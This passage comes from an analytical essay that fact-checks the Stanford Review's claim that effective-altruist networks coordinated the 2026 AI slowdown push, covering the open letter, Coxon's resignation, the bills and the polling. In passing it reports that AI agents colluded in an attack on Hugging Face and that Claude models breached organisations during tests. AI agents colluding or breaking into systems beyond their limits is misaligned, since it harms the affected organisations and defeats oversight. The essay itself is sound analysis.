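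Allen had also attended a January conference in New Orleans where about 90 political and religious leaders met in secret. Tina Nguyen of The Verge reported that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked in. The participants later published a declaration with their names on it, which showed outsiders who endorsed it but not who had chosen the guests.

#### What it shows about a law

Schachtel did not name a law that Humans First had changed. The best candidate is Trump's AI order of June 2026. On 18 May more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a letter that Humans First organised. They wanted the White House to require a review of the most powerful models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that most of the White House wanted the opposite, and that even officials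 who favoured testing had backed away from government approval.

The order that followed set up voluntary early access, without mandatory review. Google, Microsoft, xAI and others had agreed to early access before the letter appeared, so the order looks more like a continuation of that agreement than a response to Kremer. The group may have kept Republicans interested in the subject, but on the evidence so far its influence has gone no further than Kremer's meetings with members of Congress.

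Humans First would also be an odd group for Anthropic to use, since its main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including Anthropic.

### The Stanford Review's case

The Stanford Review published its article on 29 October, five weeks after the memo attacking effective altruists circulated in the White House. It bases its argument on four events. Two congressmen introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. On 28 July employees of the big AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research published their investigation of the attack on 26 August. Two weeks later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and within days Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and the heads of rival companies endorsed his call.

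The reporters connect these events through the personal and professional ties of the people involved. Page Hedley leads Guidelight AI Standards, one of the letter's two nonprofit supporters. Hedley spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. METR's founder started an EA society as a student. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, used to work at Coefficient and is married to a prominent safety researcher. The reporters also mention whom Redwood's chief executive once dated.

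Most of these ties would exist whether or not anyone had planned a campaign. Coefficient has acknowledged that it holds a large share of AI safety funding, so almost any outside group able to investigate rogue agents would have a connection to it. The OpenAI managers who asked METR and Redwood to investigate had strong reasons to want a mild report. The reporters didn't mention that request and attributed the report to the investigators' friendships.

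FTX's money is an even weaker link. The fund collapsed in November 2022, and Hedley joined Longview in 2024.

#### How accurate is it?

Other records address several of the article's statements. For the letter's size, there is a plain-text copy of the signatory list from the day of publication in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) and a later count quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The Standard's launch-day report, *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*, covers the letter's backers, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* covers the signers' employers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) describes what the agents did.

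| The Review's statement | Other evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelight and Encode supported the letter | The Standard reported it at the launch | Right |
| METR and Redwood published on 26 August | METR's report has that date | Right |
| Coefficient is among Redwood's largest donors | A grant of $36.6 million in November 2025 | Right |
| Anthropic is the primary funder of Public First | $40 million of $80 million, by Scripps News' count | Roughly right |
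| 1,300 employees signed on 28 July | 1,134 that day; 1,324 by 2 August | Wrong date |
| Signers came from each US frontier lab | Mowshowitz noted the absence of xAI | Apparently wrong |
| More than 1,200 agents colluded in the break-in | About 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR | Overstated |
| The signers called on the government to slow AI down | They asked for help in developing the tools to do so | Wrong |
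| Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute | Max Tegmark is its president | Wrong |

Five of the nine statements contain an error, and every error makes the story more dramatic or the network seem more unified. That is a reason to expect exaggeration elsewhere, but five in nine is not the article's error rate, because these are only the statements that other documents happened to cover. Most of the others concern old jobs, donations and forum accounts. To estimate the error rate, an evaluator would number every factual statement, draw 20 or 30 at random, check them against staff pages, grant lists and campaign filings, and count separately the errors that help the accusation. The funding links may prove mostly accurate, since the two in the table were.

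Some of the labels would be harder to score. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, once worked at an institute founded by Jason Crawford, whom the reporters call an effective altruist without saying why. Crawford is best known for promoting technological progress, so the label needs a source. The reporters also left out that Hedley and Adler had both worked at OpenAI, which explains at least as well how the two came to know hundreds of people at AI companies.

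### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It does not ask anybody to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as something to use if a slowdown "ever becomes necessary". Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thought so many people signed because it asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown.

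The letter acknowledged "organizational support from two independent nonprofits", Guidelight and Encode. The Review's own reporters quote this acknowledgement, and news reports named both groups the day the letter came out, so this was open organising by the test above. Readers still can't tell how much support the two groups gave, because the phrase could cover anything from web hosting to recruiting every signer.

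A larger role came out a day later, when Sam Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He may have exaggerated, since the letter was popular and he was talking to the press about his company's sense of responsibility. But if he was right, an AI company helped shape what looked like a statement by employees, and the acknowledgement of two nonprofits doesn't mention that. The reporters who set out to find hidden coordination missed this, although Axios had published it three months earlier. It also complicates their theory, because OpenAI's president funds the main super PAC that opposes strict AI rules.

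The list of signers leans towards Anthropic, whose staff supplied 533 of the first 1,134 names, or 47 per cent. Mowshowitz reproduced an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed, against 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google. The higher rate may reflect a more intense campaign inside Anthropic, or its staff may worry more. The list also contains 267 anonymous signers whom outsiders can't check. Still, nobody has reported that any signer was paid or misled, and many of the named signers wrote their own comments.

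The letter probably wasn't a reaction to the attack on Hugging Face. It doesn't mention the attack, and a week is a short time to agree a text with OpenAI and collect more than a thousand names from competing companies. The organisers had probably started before 21 July. If so, the Review was right that somebody had planned ahead, but the early start weakens its claim that the network used the attack to get the letter going. On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause, in almost the same terms as the letter.

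A stronger criticism would be that if the leading developers agree on a pace with the government's approval, they might also protect their lead over smaller rivals. One OpenAI signer, Geoff Penington, acknowledged that coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust issues. Anyone making this criticism has to show what the eventual rules would do, as with SB 53.

### Coxon's resignation

The Review's best evidence of private coordination concerns Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his resignation thread on X. His X account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes, including those of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 forecast.

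Coxon had obviously arranged the interview in advance, as people with news often do. Calvin and Kokotajlo probably knew about it in advance too. If we assume an 80 per cent chance that they would have reposted so fast if somebody had told them, and a 15 per cent chance if they had only read the Journal and gone looking, then the speed of their reposts raises the probability that they knew from 50 to 84 per cent.

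The reporters called this a premeditated media run but did not identify a publicist, a contract, a payment or anyone who introduced Coxon to the newspaper. If one of the nonprofits gave him public relations help and he kept quiet about it, that would be undisclosed organising. An email from the first person to contact the Journal could establish this. Even paid help would not show whether he believed what he wrote.

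There is some evidence that he did. Six weeks before he left Anthropic, he signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day, under his own name and with Anthropic as his employer. According to a September 2026 NDTV report, he left before his equity vested, which is an expensive way to support a publicity campaign. He might still have taken advice on timing.

The evidence of influence is stronger for the resignation than for the letter. The Review counted 175 million views and 27 members of Congress who reposted the thread. Reposting takes little effort and commits a politician to nothing, so this is evidence only that the thread got their attention. Readers then repeated the story in ways that made its support look broader. Resistbot's *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, a user-created petition from 10 September, cites both Coxon's warning and the open letter by AI employees. Coxon had signed that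 letter, so his support appears in the petition twice.

### Whether real events explain it

The rival explanation is that AI systems did alarming things, lawmakers noticed, and advocates had proposals ready. If this is right, we should find that the attack was real, that interest in regulation began before July, and that some of the people who responded have no link to the safety community.

The attack was real, and OpenAI admitted it even though this did the company serious harm. According to Mowshowitz, California's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI and a legal advocacy group has sued it. If OpenAI had staged the attack, it would have been helping its critics harm the company. The Review does not claim that the attack was staged, but its reporters wrongly call it "standalone". On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured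 tests, as Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

#### The bills

Ted Lieu introduced his AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and cited the attack in his press release. Two days is little time to draft a bill from scratch, so he probably already had a text or an outline. The idea was at least two years old, since California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Lieu had also told Politico in 2024 that he needed to know the specific threat before he could legislate, and OpenAI's disclosure provided one. An evaluator would need the earlier drafts to determine where his text came from.

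On the same day, Jay Obernolte introduced what the Review calls an amended version of the FRONTIER Act, so an earlier version existed. He was active well before the attack. In June he and the Democrat Lori Trahan were sponsoring a bill to stop states regulating AI for three years, which more than 130 civil society groups opposed, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. Public First, the safety side's election network, wants states to keep that power, so Obernolte is unlikely to be acting for the network. The Review notes that Anthropic ranks first among his campaign contributors and second among Lieu's, but gives no amounts. AI companies would probably donate to members of Congress who write AI bills in any case.

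#### Opinion before and after

Polls taken before July already showed that the public was worried about AI. Besides the Pew figures, Kremer cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 77 per cent of Republicans and 82 per cent of Democrats wanted guardrails. After the summer, the pollster David Shor found that 64 per cent of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival. These polls asked different questions, so the differences between their figures don't measure a change in opinion. Voters clearly came to care more about AI, but even after the sharp rise that Shor measured, it ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime.

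The timing of that rise slightly supports the accusers' case. Shor seems to have measured it in September, weeks after the attack and around the time of Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay. If so, publicity probably did more than the attack alone to make voters care, and people from the safety community helped with the publicity.

#### People without the ties

Washington had started paying attention before the summer. In May, the Center for AI Safety told its subscribers that the release of two new models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, had made AI safety more visible there (*AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*). A group that wanted to impress supporters would have been tempted to credit itself, so the remark counts in favour of the rival explanation. In late March, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on building data centres,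 drawing on local revolts against them (The Nation, 2026).

Some of the later support came from unlikely allies of effective altruism. Senator Josh Hawley, who questioned witnesses about the attack at a Senate hearing, had joined Richard Blumenthal in 2023 in proposing that AI developers be licensed. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay in September, six months after promoting The Dossier's accusation. He has warned about AI for more than a decade, so events may not have persuaded him, but it is even less likely that Coefficient recruited him.

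Other calls only look independent. In New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on 3 September, before Coxon resigned, the lead sponsors of the three strongest state laws on frontier models called the incidents a "warning shot". Safety groups had helped with some of those laws. Coxon wrote of "warning shots" a few days later, but the phrase is so common in the field that the match adds no evidence of coordination.

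### What the safety community could claim

An evaluator can credit the Center for AI Safety with creating Humans First, a conservative campaign group, and giving it a start-up loan. The group then organised a letter from more than 60 allies of the president. There is no sign that any of this changed a law or an order.

There is strong evidence that the safety community had access to policymakers during the slowdown debate. Three of the five witnesses at the Senate hearing came from the safety field (METR's president, the chief executive of Apollo Research and Kokotajlo). Two nonprofits helped to organise the letter, which might well have come out later or with fewer names without them. Putting the chance of that at 40 to 70 per cent seems reasonable, but it is a guess, because Anthropic and OpenAI both liked the idea and could have promoted it themselves. Advocates probably also helped Coxon's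 warning to spread faster. It is unknown how much of Lieu's and Obernolte's bills came from advocates. The chance that the community manufactured the underlying incidents is close to zero.

Several records could move these judgements:

- **Drafts of the letter.** A version from June with Encode's comments would raise the nonprofits' share of the credit, and one from OpenAI or Anthropic would lower it.
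- **Earlier texts of the two bills.** If the July version of the FRONTIER Act differs from its predecessor only in a reference to Hugging Face, the attack gave Obernolte an occasion but no new ideas. If a clause in Lieu's bill matches a model text that a safety group wrote first, the group can claim influence on the text.
- **Lobbying disclosures for July to September.** An entry for the AI Kill Switch Act would show who cared about it.
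- **Tax filings for 2026.** The Center's filing should show the size of its loan to Humans First if the loan was still outstanding at the end of the year. Most nonprofits will file during 2027.
- **Reports to donors.** If Encode or Guidelight tells a funder in 2027 that it organised Coxon's publicity, an evaluator should treat that as a boast and ask to see the emails.
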